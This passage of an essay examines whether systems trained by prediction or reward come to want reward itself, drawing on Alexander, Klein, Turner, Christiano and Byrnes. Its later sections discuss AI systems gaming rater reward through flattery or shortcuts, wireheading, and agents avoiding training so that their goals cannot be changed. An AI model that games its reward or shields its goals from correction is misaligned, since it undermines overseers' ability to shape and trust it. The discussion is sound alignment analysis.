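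The child ends up believing that three plus three is six, which is a belief about numbers rather than about what the teacher will say. If the teacher mistakenly says "seven", her prediction of his next word is false, but her belief is still true, and she may well correct him. She can also use the belief when there is no teacher, for instance to work out how many plates to put out when two families of three come to dinner.

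Another child might have learned only that the sound "six" follows the sound "three plus three is". He would give the right answer in class but not know what to do with the plates. Prediction error could have trained both, so we can't tell what they believe just from how they learned.

Alexander uses the example in a February 2026 essay about AI language models. He argues that many people confuse levels of optimisation when they dismiss these models as "just next-token predictors", where a token is a word or a piece of one. Evolution and prediction may both have shaped the child's brain, but when she does a sum she is remembering to carry the one, not thinking about sex or what she will hear next.

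Prediction can produce knowledge of the world because good predictions often require it. In another of Alexander's examples, someone meets a tiger. The best way to predict the sight of it leaping, the roar and the pain in one's arm is to know things about tigers, such as that they often pounce. Circuits that nobody fully understands turn "tigers often pounce" into an estimate of where this tiger will land. The person notices only having thought about it and realised where the tiger would land.

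Alexander's example of line breaks comes from the language model Claude, which has to predict when the next break is due when it produces text with lines of a fixed width. Alexander reports that researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that the model represents each position in the line as a point on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, in a six-dimensional space. Giving each position its own dimension might take 100 dimensions, and a single number that rises along the line would be too coarse. The model compares the position with the line's width by rotating one curve against another.

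Alexander calls his explanation of the geometry half-hearted, but his point doesn't depend on the details. The model's task was to predict the next token, and it did so by keeping track of a length and comparing it with another. He adds that human brains probably contain equally strange codes. Some researchers say that cells that help people keep track of where they are use a doughnut-shaped pattern in many dimensions, but people find their way around without thinking about that shape.

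### Objections to the levels argument

Alexander gives good reason to reject the inference that a system shaped by prediction thinks only about what comes next. But he hasn't shown that any particular system has beliefs about numbers or tigers, as the boy who can't count plates illustrates. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro lists the next-token argument among several in which critics accept that a performance is impressive but deny that it is evidence of intelligence. He allows that a single objection to how a system works can be sound, but he faults critics who can't say what evidence would change their minds. In the boy's case, that evidence is easy to specify: he would have to count the plates correctly.

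A more serious objection is that people may not learn mainly by prediction. Alexander writes that neuroscientists increasingly treat predictive coding, the learning method in the theory, as a key organising principle of the brain. The philosopher Colin Klein is much more sceptical. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, Klein (2020) asks what would happen if you opened your front door and saw an elephant. According to the theory, the higher levels of your brain receive only the error, and they have to revise their model of your living room from that.

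If the error signal carries a single bit, it can indicate only that the prediction was wrong, and the brain would have to keep guessing. If the signal gives the full difference between the prediction and the elephant, it contains as much information as a description of the elephant, so the brain could send the description instead and skip the prediction. A signal between these extremes needs less capacity than the full difference but more rounds of guessing, which could take too long if the animal is dangerous.

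Klein accepts that more modest models based on prediction error succeed, including models of early vision, movement control and learning from reward. This agrees with the evidence on dopamine, where an error signal also turned out to be one teaching signal among several. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, some supporters see the theory as part of an explanation of how living things organise themselves, while others would restrict it to the brain or even to some of what the brain does.

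The story about the teacher's next word is therefore not an established account of how children learn arithmetic. But the distinction it illustrates holds even if the story is wrong. If the child learned through the teacher's praise, or worked the sum out on her fingers, her belief would still be about numbers. Alexander's comparison between people and language models would be weaker, however, because it requires both to learn largely by prediction.

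### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

The child's brain contains a great deal of information that she doesn't believe in any ordinary sense. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich called a state *subdoxastic* if it helps to produce a person's beliefs without being a belief itself. He thought that beliefs have two features that subdoxastic states lack. A person can become conscious of her beliefs, and she can combine them with her other beliefs to draw conclusions.

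Drayson gives the two standard examples. Children become competent speakers although they hear too little to work out all the rules, so linguists who follow Noam Chomsky suppose that a grammar is stored in children's brains. Vision scientists who follow David Marr suppose that early visual processing turns information about light intensity into information about edges and surfaces. People can't discover the equations for this processing by introspection.

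A linguist's brain might even use a certain rule to produce his speech while he believes that, if people have this rule, his favourite theory is false. He might still keep the theory. If he believed that people have the rule, he could conclude that the theory is false, but the rule stored in his brain isn't available to his reasoning.

By these standards, prediction errors are subdoxastic. When the teacher says "six", an error changes some connections in the child's brain, but she can't say how large it was, or reason that it was smaller than yesterday's and that she must be improving. She may notice that she is surprised, but Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation with Friston, points out that this feeling is different from a prediction error. If the woman in the pizzeria really perceives a pink elephant in the middle of the room, then an elephant is the interpretation that best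 reduces her brain's surprise at the signals from her eyes, even though she herself is astonished.

The distinction is even clearer for neural codes. If the woman reads an article about doughnut-shaped patterns, she gains a belief about how her brain keeps track of places. She still can't observe the patterns by introspection, and the belief doesn't change how she finds her way home. Alexander likewise says that nobody could have discovered Claude's helices by asking Claude.

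A predictive brain's model of the world contains both beliefs and subdoxastic states. In Alexander's example, "Tigers often pounce" is near the top of the model and has both of Stich's features. A person can say it, and she can infer from it that she should keep her distance. The estimate of exactly where the tiger will land comes from the same model, but most of the calculation behind it has neither feature.

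Drayson warns against confusing this with the line between the personal and the subpersonal. Stich, like Fodor and Lycan, took beliefs to be states of the brain's subsystems, so on his view some of what the woman's brain represents is what she believes. Dennett was stricter, and Roth (2015) explains in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* that for him, even a good computational reason to say that a neural event has a certain content doesn't entitle us to attribute that content to the person.

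A mental state could have one of Stich's two features, conscious access and use in reasoning, without the other. A blog essay that shares his title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asks about someone with conscious access to a principle of syntax, to test which feature matters more. It would be hard to classify that person's state as a belief or as subdoxastic. Prediction errors and neural codes are easier to classify because they normally have neither feature.

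### Why not sit in a dark room?

One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that prediction leaves out motive, since people also produce the next word and have reasons for choosing it. Critics of predictive processing have long made a similar point. If brains minimise surprise, they ask, why don't people stay in a dark, silent room where everything that happens is predictable?

Friston answers that a signal is surprising only relative to a model. Friston and colleagues distinguish H(s), which measures how much the signals vary, from H(s | m), the average surprise they cause in an organism with model m. A dark room makes H(s) very low, but it makes H(s | m) low only for animals whose models predict darkness, such as species that evolved to live in caves. Humans have evolved to expect food, company and things to do, so an empty room soon surprises us and we leave.

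Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, worries that if we may credit an animal with whatever expectations fit its behaviour, the principle becomes true by definition. Friston partly agrees. He says that dark-room creatures "can only exist if they can exist", calls the tautology deliberate and compares it to one in the theory of natural selection. In his view, the principle is a description of living things, not a mechanism.

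A brain still needs a mechanism that gets its owner out of the room. One proposal uses the case in which w is close to 0. Suppose the woman's brain predicts a full stomach with very high precision. As she gets hungry, her stomach's signals stop matching the prediction, but the prediction doesn't change, so the only way to remove the error is to eat. Researchers call such predictions stubborn or optimistic.

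In a 2020 reply to critics, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark credit this optimism with leading us "out of the dark corners of the world". They point out that depression seems to go with both greater realism and weaker motivation. On their account, there is no essential difference between a desire and a prediction. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues add that a brain that minimises its errors over the long term will explore now, which also leads it out of dark rooms.

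A natural complaint is that this just relabels desires as predictions. That would be harmless if predictions could do everything desires do, as Clark thinks they can. In *Beyond desire?*, he argues that desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs", which he puts in quotation marks because he doesn't mean beliefs in the everyday sense. Klein thinks predictions can't replace desires. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), he argues that proposals for escaping the dark room either don't fit the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. He thinks the free-energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

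One difficulty Klein raises concerns perception. In most versions of the theory, a person perceives whatever her brain's best hypothesis predicts. If a hungry woman's brain acts by predicting a full stomach, she ought to feel full. Klein says that, taken literally, this would mean we act because we hallucinate our goals, which he calls absurd. He credits the point to Wolfgang Schwartz.

Klein later made an argument about learning, which Junker and colleagues set out. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make someone drink only if it resists contrary evidence. Otherwise, she would conclude from a long walk without water that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But the prediction has to change as soon as she learns that her tap water is contaminated. Adding an exception for contaminated water wouldn't be enough, because the prediction would need one for every other situation in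 which drinking is a bad idea, and that list is endless. If her desires are separate from her beliefs, she can keep her beliefs about thirst and water and just stop wanting to drink the tap water.

Supporters are still working on a reply. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, think the most promising one starts from the idea that the brain gives certain predictions priority over others. Junker and colleagues argue that newer models have in effect brought desires back. An agent in these models scores each possible course of action by its expected free energy:

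expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Ambiguity is lower if the agent would learn something from an action, and risk is lower if the action would bring it close to its *preferred outcomes*. The lower the total of the two, the more likely the agent is to choose that action. The models store preferred outcomes separately from what the agent has learned about the world. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red and explores a place where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red.

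They also discuss an attempt by Sajid and colleagues (2021) to have agents learn preferences in the same way as beliefs. These agents come to prefer whatever they encounter most often. Junker and colleagues compare them to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he must love spaghetti. In simulations where obstacles were more common than the goal, the agent learned to seek the obstacles.

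With either kind of model, the woman's goal still differs from what her brain minimises. Even if her wish for company is a stubborn prediction that she will be with her friends, it represents being with them. The prediction gets her to the restaurant through her brain's reduction of error, but she needn't have that in mind. If low error were her goal, a pill that made her expect to spend every evening alone should suit her just as well as pizza with her friends. She would presumably refuse it, because she would still be without them.

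The optimistic version does threaten the difference between expecting something and wanting it. On her way to the restaurant, the woman may think her friends will probably cancel but badly want them not to. Clark could say her brain makes two predictions, on different timescales or with different precision. But one has to change with the evidence and the other has to persist despite it, which is very close to the ordinary distinction between belief and desire.

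We can learn even less about her goals from the free-energy principle itself. Junker and colleagues describe a reading on which we can treat any self-organising system as if it minimised free energy, though the mechanisms are quite different in rocks, oil drops and people. This is as-if optimisation again, and it is compatible with her wanting almost anything. The newer models do specify what an agent wants, but mostly don't explain how it came to want it. Junker and colleagues see no reason why these models couldn't use an explanation from reinforcement learning, which has a separate signal for value.

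## How can learning from reward produce a mind that wants something else?

Suppose the evening goes well, and a week later the woman is keener to go out for pizza. If she has learned from reward, something in her brain changed after the first bite. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner traces this change using an example of pizza with friends after work. The taste of the pizza triggers the reward signal, which triggers credit assignment. This process picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite and makes them more likely in similar situations.

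How this changes her goals depends on what those thoughts were about. Turner suggests she might have thought that it would be fun to see her friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, that she had just ordered and should take out her wallet, and that there was a slice in front of her and she was hungry. None of these thoughts is about reward, so credit assignment makes her more inclined to think about her friends and act on that thought, without making her more inclined to think about reward.

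The result would be different if she had been thinking, "This pizza is going to activate my reward circuitry." That thought would get some of the credit, and over many evenings she would come to act more for the sake of reward. Even then, she would also have needed thoughts about where the shop was and when to go inside, and credit assignment would strengthen those too.

### What the learning rule does with reward

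The same point shows up in the mathematics of *policy-gradient methods*, a family of algorithms that adjust a learner's policy directly. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s and then collects a total reward of R. A simple version of the rule is:

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the learner's adjustable numbers, such as the strengths of its connections, and Δθ is the change in them. π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. α is the learning rate.

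A learner might have one score for going out and one for staying in, which it turns into probabilities. Both options start out equally likely. The learner goes out and receives a reward of 1. With α at one half, the usual form of the rule raises the probability of going out from 50 to 62 per cent, and a second rewarded evening raises it to 71 per cent. A reward of 0 would have left the probabilities unchanged.

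R affects only the size and direction of the change. The policy chooses an action based on the state, which might include a message from a friend but need not include R. So a learner can get better at collecting reward even if nothing inside it represents reward.

The rule also shows that "strengthening thoughts" is a simplification. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. The rule makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and the changes that achieve this depend on what the learner is already like. Turner expects learning to build on existing concepts. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and then gets a fright from a bear might learn to run from large furry animals. If he is right, the woman's evening would build on her concepts of friends and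 food, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

### What would count as wanting reward?

On an ordinary evening, the woman gets pizza, her friends' company and a reward signal together, so we can't tell from her behaviour which of them she is after. Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Getting a lot of reward is not enough to make her one. She would also have to choose the signal over the pizza when she could have only one of them.

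This is a test of behaviour, and Turner allows that an agent could pass it without explicitly representing reward, so it differs slightly from asking whether reward is a represented goal. But if the woman represented reward as her most important goal, she should choose the signal over the pizza.

Turner applies the idea to a robot and a trainer who presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. He suggests calling the button's signal a "cognition-updater" instead of a reward, because "reward" makes it sound like something the robot must enjoy. If the robot works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again. But a robot that has learned to care about putting rubbish away has no obvious reason to want that. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since a robot that came to care about button-pressing would leave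 the rubbish on the floor.

Turner thinks people usually avoid *wireheading*, or producing the reward signal directly, for a similar reason. Someone who loves dogs can see that they would neglect their dogs if they came to care only about the signal. He accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and he expects many learners to value it a little, but not as their main motive.

People expect learning from reward to produce a mind that wants reward partly because textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward, and mathematicians have proved that some algorithms find the policy that gets the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimate of the value of every possible state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough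 of these steps, the drug's value reaches the learner's present location, and the learner sets off to take it.

The proof works only if the algorithm takes every state into account, including states the learner has never visited. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. People learn from the small part of the world they have experienced, so the theorems don't imply that their brains will make them cross the world for a drug. This removes one argument that learning must produce reward optimisers, although a learner could still become one.

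### Selection for reward and for what accompanies it

Another argument is that training keeps whatever gets more reward, so it will eventually produce an agent that tries to get reward. Turner answers that, by the same reasoning, natural selection should have produced people who try to maximise their reproductive success, and it did not.

He also has an answer that doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose that during training an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a certain place, and that this place contains the only red object. Training that selects for getting reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the place and for reaching red objects. An agent that wants any one of the three will do equally well, so we can't infer from its success that it wants reward, just as we can't infer that it wants red objects.

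The woman's rewarding evenings also had many things in common, such as her friends, the conversation, the smell of pizza and a release of dopamine. Learning that favoured the dopamine also favoured the conversation. We can't tell from this argument which of them she came to want, but dopamine's role as the reward signal that shaped her learning isn't enough reason to think she wanted the dopamine itself.

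"If and only if" is a strong condition, though. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to Turner's argument in the comments on his essay. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so learning should favour agents that choose this way over time. He thought Turner's conclusion would follow only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

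Suppose one of the woman's friends becomes tedious, and evenings with him stop producing much reward. If she cared only about reward, she would stop seeing him at once, but if she cared about her friends, she might keep seeing him for months. On each of those evenings, she would get slightly less reward than if she cared only about reward.

Richard Ngo replied to Christiano's argument by saying that an agent that has explored only part of its environment may settle on goals other than reward before learning is complete. Both could be right, since Christiano's point is about what learning favours in the long run and Ngo's is about what it has produced so far. Ngo's point is important for people because a human life is too short to try most of the situations a person could. But people constantly have evenings that differ slightly in how rewarding they are, so Turner's perfect overlap can't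 fully explain why people want things other than reward.

In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that his essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods. A model-free learner learns which actions have led to reward, without learning how the world works and using that knowledge to plan. Turner had originally written that he had also considered a few model-based set-ups, in which the learner does plan, and thought the main lessons carried over.

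The note matters because people plan, as the woman does when she finds the restaurant closed. An argument that covers only model-free learners can't explain how she acquires the goals that guide such plans.

### An agent and an editor

Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which Turner quotes, is about learners that plan. He thinks the human brain is one of them. Such a learner builds a model of the world and learns to predict how much reward different situations will bring. It can't look up the true reward for a situation it has only imagined, so it has to rely on its prediction, which can be wrong. For instance, a person might expect to dislike watching a film a second time but like it even better.

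Byrnes suggests thinking of this learner as an agent with desires, which understands the world and makes plans, joined to a "little demon" that edits those desires. The agent begins with no desires. The demon sees both the reward signal and the agent's own assessment of how well its desires are being met, and it changes the desires to bring that assessment into line with the reward. If the agent gives a situation 10 points of desire and the situation produces a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire.

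The editor only calculates a reward prediction error, the difference between expected and actual reward, and assigns credit for it. It has no concept of friends or pizza, or of why some things produce reward. When an error occurs, it might simply make whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment more or less desirable.

Byrnes calls the whole system a reward-maximising agent, while the agent inside it acts on its desires. These descriptions are compatible. The editor keeps adjusting what the agent wants so that the system tends to collect more reward, which an observer can describe as maximising. The agent itself might represent and plan for dinner with friends. If we count both parts as the woman, she maximises reward in the as-if sense, but we have to look at the planning part to find out what she wants.

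In the algorithm, how desirable the agent finds an evening out is the learner's estimate of the reward it will bring. A sceptic might therefore argue that the agent's desires are only predictions of reward, and that if the woman chooses plans by that estimate, she is choosing them for the reward.

It depends on how the number works in her planning. Suppose she reads that an electrode could set off the same signal without any pizza or friends. In Byrnes's picture, this doesn't make the electrode as attractive as the evening out, because reading about it changes her model of the world, and only the editor can make a new thing appealing. If the number worked like a belief about reward, the news alone should make the electrode that attractive. The number therefore measures how much she wants to be with her friends, even though past reward set its size and a scientist could use it to predict future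 reward.

This answer depends on the parts being connected as Byrnes describes. An engineer could build a planner that searched its model of the world for whatever would produce the biggest reward signal, and this planner would seek out the electrode. Whether the human brain resembles Byrnes's learner or the engineer's planner is a question for neuroscience.

Byrnes also cares about some of the changes his brain could make to his desires and not others. He wouldn't mind if it gradually reversed his preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry, but he would mind very much if it gradually made him stop loving his children. Someone who wanted only reward would have no reason to object to either change, as long as the new desires brought at least as much reward as the old ones.

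### Which thoughts get the credit?

Byrnes accepts that learners like this can come to want reward. If a person has the reward signal itself in mind when an unexpected reward arrives, learning would make the signal more desirable to them. But it would do the same for food, friendship or anything else on their mind at the time. Byrnes lists three factors that affect how much of the credit is likely to go to the idea of reward.

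One factor is timing. If credit goes mainly to what happens just before a prediction error, the smell of the pizza and the sight of the slice come at the right time to receive it, but the reward signal comes too late to be a good candidate. Timing is only a partial explanation, because the woman could think about the coming reward before she takes a bite, and that thought would come early enough to receive credit.

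Another factor is what Byrnes calls priors, a built-in bias towards some explanations over others. He suggests that when simple sensory features predict a reward, the brain may favour them over abstract ideas as the explanation. For example, it may credit a sweet taste rather than "activity in my dopamine neurons", which most people learn about from reading, if at all. Byrnes bases this suggestion on differences between brain areas and says he is still confused about how it works, so it is the most speculative of the three factors.

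Finally, the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too. By then, candy already predicts the reward well, so there is almost no error left and the editor changes almost nothing. Learning about the signals therefore doesn't make her want them.

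We can work this out using the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a formula from the 1970s for learning about several cues at once:

ΔV = α(r − ΣV)

V is the value of one cue, r is the reward, and ΣV is the total value of all the cues present. If these cues all have the same learning rate α, their values change by the same amount, ΔV. The rule resembles the temporal-difference method but ignores the timing of events within a trial. Suppose α is one half, r is 1, and the child eats candy five times before she first thinks of a signal in her brain.

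| Trial | Error at the start | Value of "eating candy" afterwards | Value of "signal in my brain" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | – |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | – |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | – |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.969 | – |
| 6 (both in mind) | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

After five trials, "eating candy" has a value of 0.969, which leaves an error of 0.031. On the sixth trial the two ideas share this error, so each gains about 0.016. Their values now add up to 1, so the error is zero. The value of "signal in my brain" then stays at about 0.016, however many more times she eats candy with both ideas in mind.

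If she had had both ideas in mind from the beginning, each would have gained 0.5 in value on the first trial, and learning would have stopped there. The difference between 0.5 and 0.016 comes entirely from the order in which she acquired the ideas.

The signal itself was present every time she ate candy, but only the idea of the signal counts as a cue in this calculation, and the child didn't have that idea. Turner also used to argue from the order in which learners acquire ideas. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he explains that people come to value their friends and interests long before they learn about the brain's reward system. He no longer makes this argument about language models, because they have read about reward before any training with reward begins.

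The calculation also assumes that the reward stays the same size. If something produced a much larger reward than candy ever had, a new error would be divided among the ideas in her mind, and "signal in my brain" might gain considerable value.

### Does blocking happen in animals?

Byrnes links "finders keepers" to blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue presented with one that already predicts food. According to *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, Leon Kamin discovered the effect in rats. He argued that an animal learns only if the outcome surprises it. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* explains that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner then built this idea into their rule.

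An animal might respond weakly to any cue it has met only alongside another, so a weak response to the added cue isn't enough to show blocking. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes a design that controls for this. People first learn that apples cause an allergic reaction in an imaginary patient. They then see apples together with a second food, followed by the reaction. They also see two new foods together, again followed by the reaction. If blocking occurs, they should expect the reaction less from the food paired with apples than from either of the two new foods, although all three preceded it equally often.

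Blocking also occurs in animals very distantly related to us. Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, demonstrated it in crickets and tried to find out why it happens. Prediction error is one possible explanation. Another is that an animal may learn little about the new cue because it has stopped paying attention to it, but they report evidence against this in their crickets.

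In rats, however, the effect is less dependable than textbooks suggest. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to reproduce it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, thinks they tested a distorted version of the effect. He questions how noticeable and independent their cues were, their repeated test trials, and their reliance on a single type of control. Soto had already criticised the study's concepts and methods. Maes and colleagues accepted some problems of interpretation but maintained that their failures were meaningful.

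If Seraganian is right, blocking is real but needs suitable cues and careful testing, so it would still be a problem to treat it as a general law. The idea of a reward signal is very different from the lights and sounds in these experiments, and a person may have other thoughts about it that affect what she learns. The figure of 0.016 is a prediction from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and we shouldn't assume that a child's brain would leave the idea of reward with so little value.

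Byrnes's more general picture doesn't depend on blocking. Without blocking, every idea the woman had in mind while enjoying an evening out would gain value. The idea of her friends would gain value every evening, and the idea of reward would gain value on the evenings when she thought about it, so she might end up wanting both.

### Was Turner's point new?

Some of Turner's readers agreed with him but thought they had already made his point. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk had helped to write *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which warned in 2019 that a trained system might pursue something other than the objective it was trained on. In the comments on Turner's essay, van Merwijk said that paper contained the entire basic idea. Hubinger thought most alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals, understood it by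 then.

Van Merwijk asked Turner to compare two statements. In both, a reward function affects behaviour only by reinforcing what is already in the learner, and it doesn't encode the learner's goal. They differ only in whether a reward function is an objective. Everything that happens during learning is the same under both, so van Merwijk saw only a difference in wording.

Turner replied that the wording misleads people, and compared it to calling a blue cake red. He said a senior researcher had privately made this kind of mistake when predicting the result of a particular training set-up. He later reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, an earlier essay by Vladimir Mikulik, and concluded that at least some people had understood the point before him. His own essay had already credited Mikulik with observing that reward can optimise an agent without the agent optimising for reward.

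Turner and Daniel Filan, another commenter, also disagreed about what "rewards" meant in a paper on animal learning. Turner had quoted the paper's statement that animals learn to achieve goals such as maximising their expected future rewards. Filan thought "rewards" meant things like tasty food and mating. If so, the statement is quite plausible, because it means that animals pursue things they value. Turner thought the word meant the reward signal, in which case the statement is exactly the claim he rejects.

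The forum essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* offers a way to avoid this confusion. It distinguishes a learner's *target states*, the situations its policy leads it to pursue, from its *success metric*, the quantity training uses to score it. For the woman, being with her friends is a target state and reward is the success metric. People who say reward is her goal may just mean that it is the metric, and they are wrong only if they then expect her to choose the electrode.

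Much of the dispute is therefore about words, and the claim that training can produce goals other than reward is older than Turner's essay. But Turner also explains which thoughts reward is likely to strengthen, and his definition of a reward optimiser lets us test whether he is wrong about a particular agent.

### Why the circuit exists and what sets it off

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske makes a distinction that clarifies what reward explains. The *triggering cause* of a behaviour is what sets it off now. The *structuring cause* is whatever arranged things so that this trigger would lead to this behaviour rather than another.

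In a thermostat, for example, a drop in room temperature triggers the heating. The structuring cause is the electrician's work in connecting the thermostat to the boiler. If she had connected it to the garage door, the same drop in temperature would have opened the door. Someone who asks why the heating came on might be asking about either cause, and both answers can be true.

A message about pizza on the woman's phone triggers her decision to go. Years of rewarding evenings are the structuring cause, because they built the circuits that turn such a message into a plan to see her friends. So a neuroscientist who says she goes out because of reward can be right about why she has these circuits, and the woman can also be right that she is going in order to see her friends.

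The separation isn't complete in a brain. Past reward also left her with estimates of value, which affect how she compares the plan with staying at home. But an estimate can come from past reward and affect what she does now without reward being the goal of her plan.

The history of learning still has something to do with what she wants. Dretske thought that this history helps explain how the meaning of a mental state can affect behaviour. Suppose a state of her brain reliably indicates that her friends are nearby. If learning connected this state to the movements of going to join them *because* it indicated that, then what the state indicates helps explain why she moves as she does.

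On this account, reward helped to select the connection, but the brain state indicates that her friends are there. Some philosophers define desire itself in terms of reward. They would need to explain why a signal that helped to build her desire should also determine what the desire is for.

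## When does a mind come to want the reward itself?

Reward can help build a desire without being what the desire is for. So the woman in the pizzeria may want her friends' company now, but she is still learning, and one day she may understand very well what has been training her. Paul Christiano objected to Turner that learning should, over time, favour agents that choose whatever they expect to be rewarded. His objection is a reason to think that understanding her training would change what she wants.

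### The case that training favours reward

A learner could follow either of two rules, "do the task" or "do whatever I expect to bring reward". If it understands little about its situation, the second rule is useless because it can't tell what will bring reward. Once it understands its situation well, the second rule leads it to do the task only when that brings the most reward. It then gets at least as much reward as it would by always doing the task, and more whenever the two rules lead to different actions.

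Suppose a learner meets 100 situations. In 95 of them, doing the task earns a reward of 1, and in the other 5, only a shortcut earns it. A learner that always does the task collects 95, and one that always goes for reward collects 100. The difference is small, but a process that strengthens whatever earns more reward will keep pushing the learner towards going for reward.

Christiano thinks that an AI system that learns from people's ratings, for example, can almost always get slightly higher ratings by predicting what people will rate highest than by trying to do the task well. A student who works out what a particular teacher likes to read has a similar advantage over one who only tries to write a good essay.

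One possible objection is that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward if the learner never has any. Christiano answered that, by the same reasoning, it would be surprising that GPT-3, a language model, ever came to deal with the meanings of words. Turner replied that training builds what a learner needs to choose its actions. To turn right at the correct point in a maze, it has to distinguish exits from walls, but it doesn't have to represent the number in a computer's memory that records its reward. Turner's answer is a good one if the exit and the reward always go together. But in the five situations with a shortcut, a learner that represents what causes the reward will do better than one that represents only exits and walls.

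Richard Ngo replied that a learner may settle on other goals before it has explored enough. How much this helps depends on the shortcut, because training can't strengthen a choice that the learner never makes. If it meets five shortcuts a year and tries one in every thousand, it will take a shortcut about once in 200 years. But a student can stumble on flattery much sooner, because essays vary anyway and some will happen to please the teacher more. So we should expect learners to find small, common departures from the task much more easily than rare and drastic ones, such as having an electrode put in their brains.

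Even a learner that learns many small departures might not come to want reward. A student who got better marks for flattery may simply have become a flatterer, and may keep flattering people after he leaves school, when it earns him nothing. Steven Byrnes also pointed out that Christiano's comparison holds only if other things are equal. Some training methods penalise certain solutions, such as complicated ones, and the penalty can outweigh a slightly higher reward.

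### Avoiding the reward

A learner that already has goals can also interfere with its own training. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1. A blueberry at the end of a maze would give a reward of 100. If the agent ate it, it would learn to seek blueberries and would then collect fewer raspberries. An agent that wants raspberries and foresees this has a reason to stay out of the maze, and as long as it does, the blueberry's reward can't change what it wants.

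Byrnes says he avoids highly addictive drugs in the same way. If he is right, an agent with some foresight might refuse to enter Christiano's five situations.

Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre. If the agent can predict how the blueberry would change it, he argued, it can also predict the reward, so it should get the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a model it has learned, would get it. A third commenter replied that such an agent still chooses its actions using a value function, and this agent learned its values from raspberries.

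They may both be right, but about different agents. A program that searches for the largest predicted reward will take the blueberry, but many people avoid a drug partly because they know it would be intensely rewarding. Turner adds that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before anyone knew about reward circuits.

An agent might also protect its love of raspberries by eating blueberries, if blueberries earn more reward. One reader thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* predicted this. Byrnes explained that it depends on what the learning process changes. An agent preserves its goal by scoring well if the process keeps or discards whole agents according to their total reward, much as natural selection does with fitness. But if the process adjusts an agent's desires after each experience, the agent preserves its goal by avoiding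 experiences that would change it. Learning within a human life is more like the second process, so a person who wants to go on loving her friends should avoid the drug.

This kind of protection fails if a mind gets the reward before it can foresee the effects. In the 1950s, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. This is a simple form of wireheading, and a rat presumably can't consider how pressing the lever will affect its other interests. Turner accepts in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an AI system that hit its reward button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee the effects of pressing it, and compares this to keeping cocaine away from infants.

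### What the convergence theorems prove

Christiano describes a tendency, whereas mathematicians have proved that some algorithms are certain to find the policy that gets the most reward. Value iteration, the algorithm in Turner's example of a drug on the other side of the world, goes through every state and replaces its value with the best that any action there can offer:

new V(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of r + γV(s′)

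Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the values settle, and the learner then does best by always choosing the action with the highest value. Suppose that taking the drug is worth 100, the journey brings no reward, staying at home brings a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and γ is 0.9. The place one step from the drug then has a value of 90, the place before that 81, and a home ten steps away about 35. Staying at home is worth only 10, so the learner leaves for the drug.

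Value iteration can work this out without trying any actions because the programmer supplies the reward and the result of each one. Most learners have to discover these for themselves. In 1992, Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that one method for doing so, Q-learning, also reaches the correct values. Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. The proof assumes that the learner tries each action in each state infinitely many times and that its learning rate falls in a suitable way.

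No living creature meets this condition, because some actions would kill it the first time it tried them. Byrnes points out that meeting it would also mean taking cocaine many times, which would lead to addiction. He thinks an agent with enough foresight to avoid fatal actions could use the same foresight to avoid cocaine.

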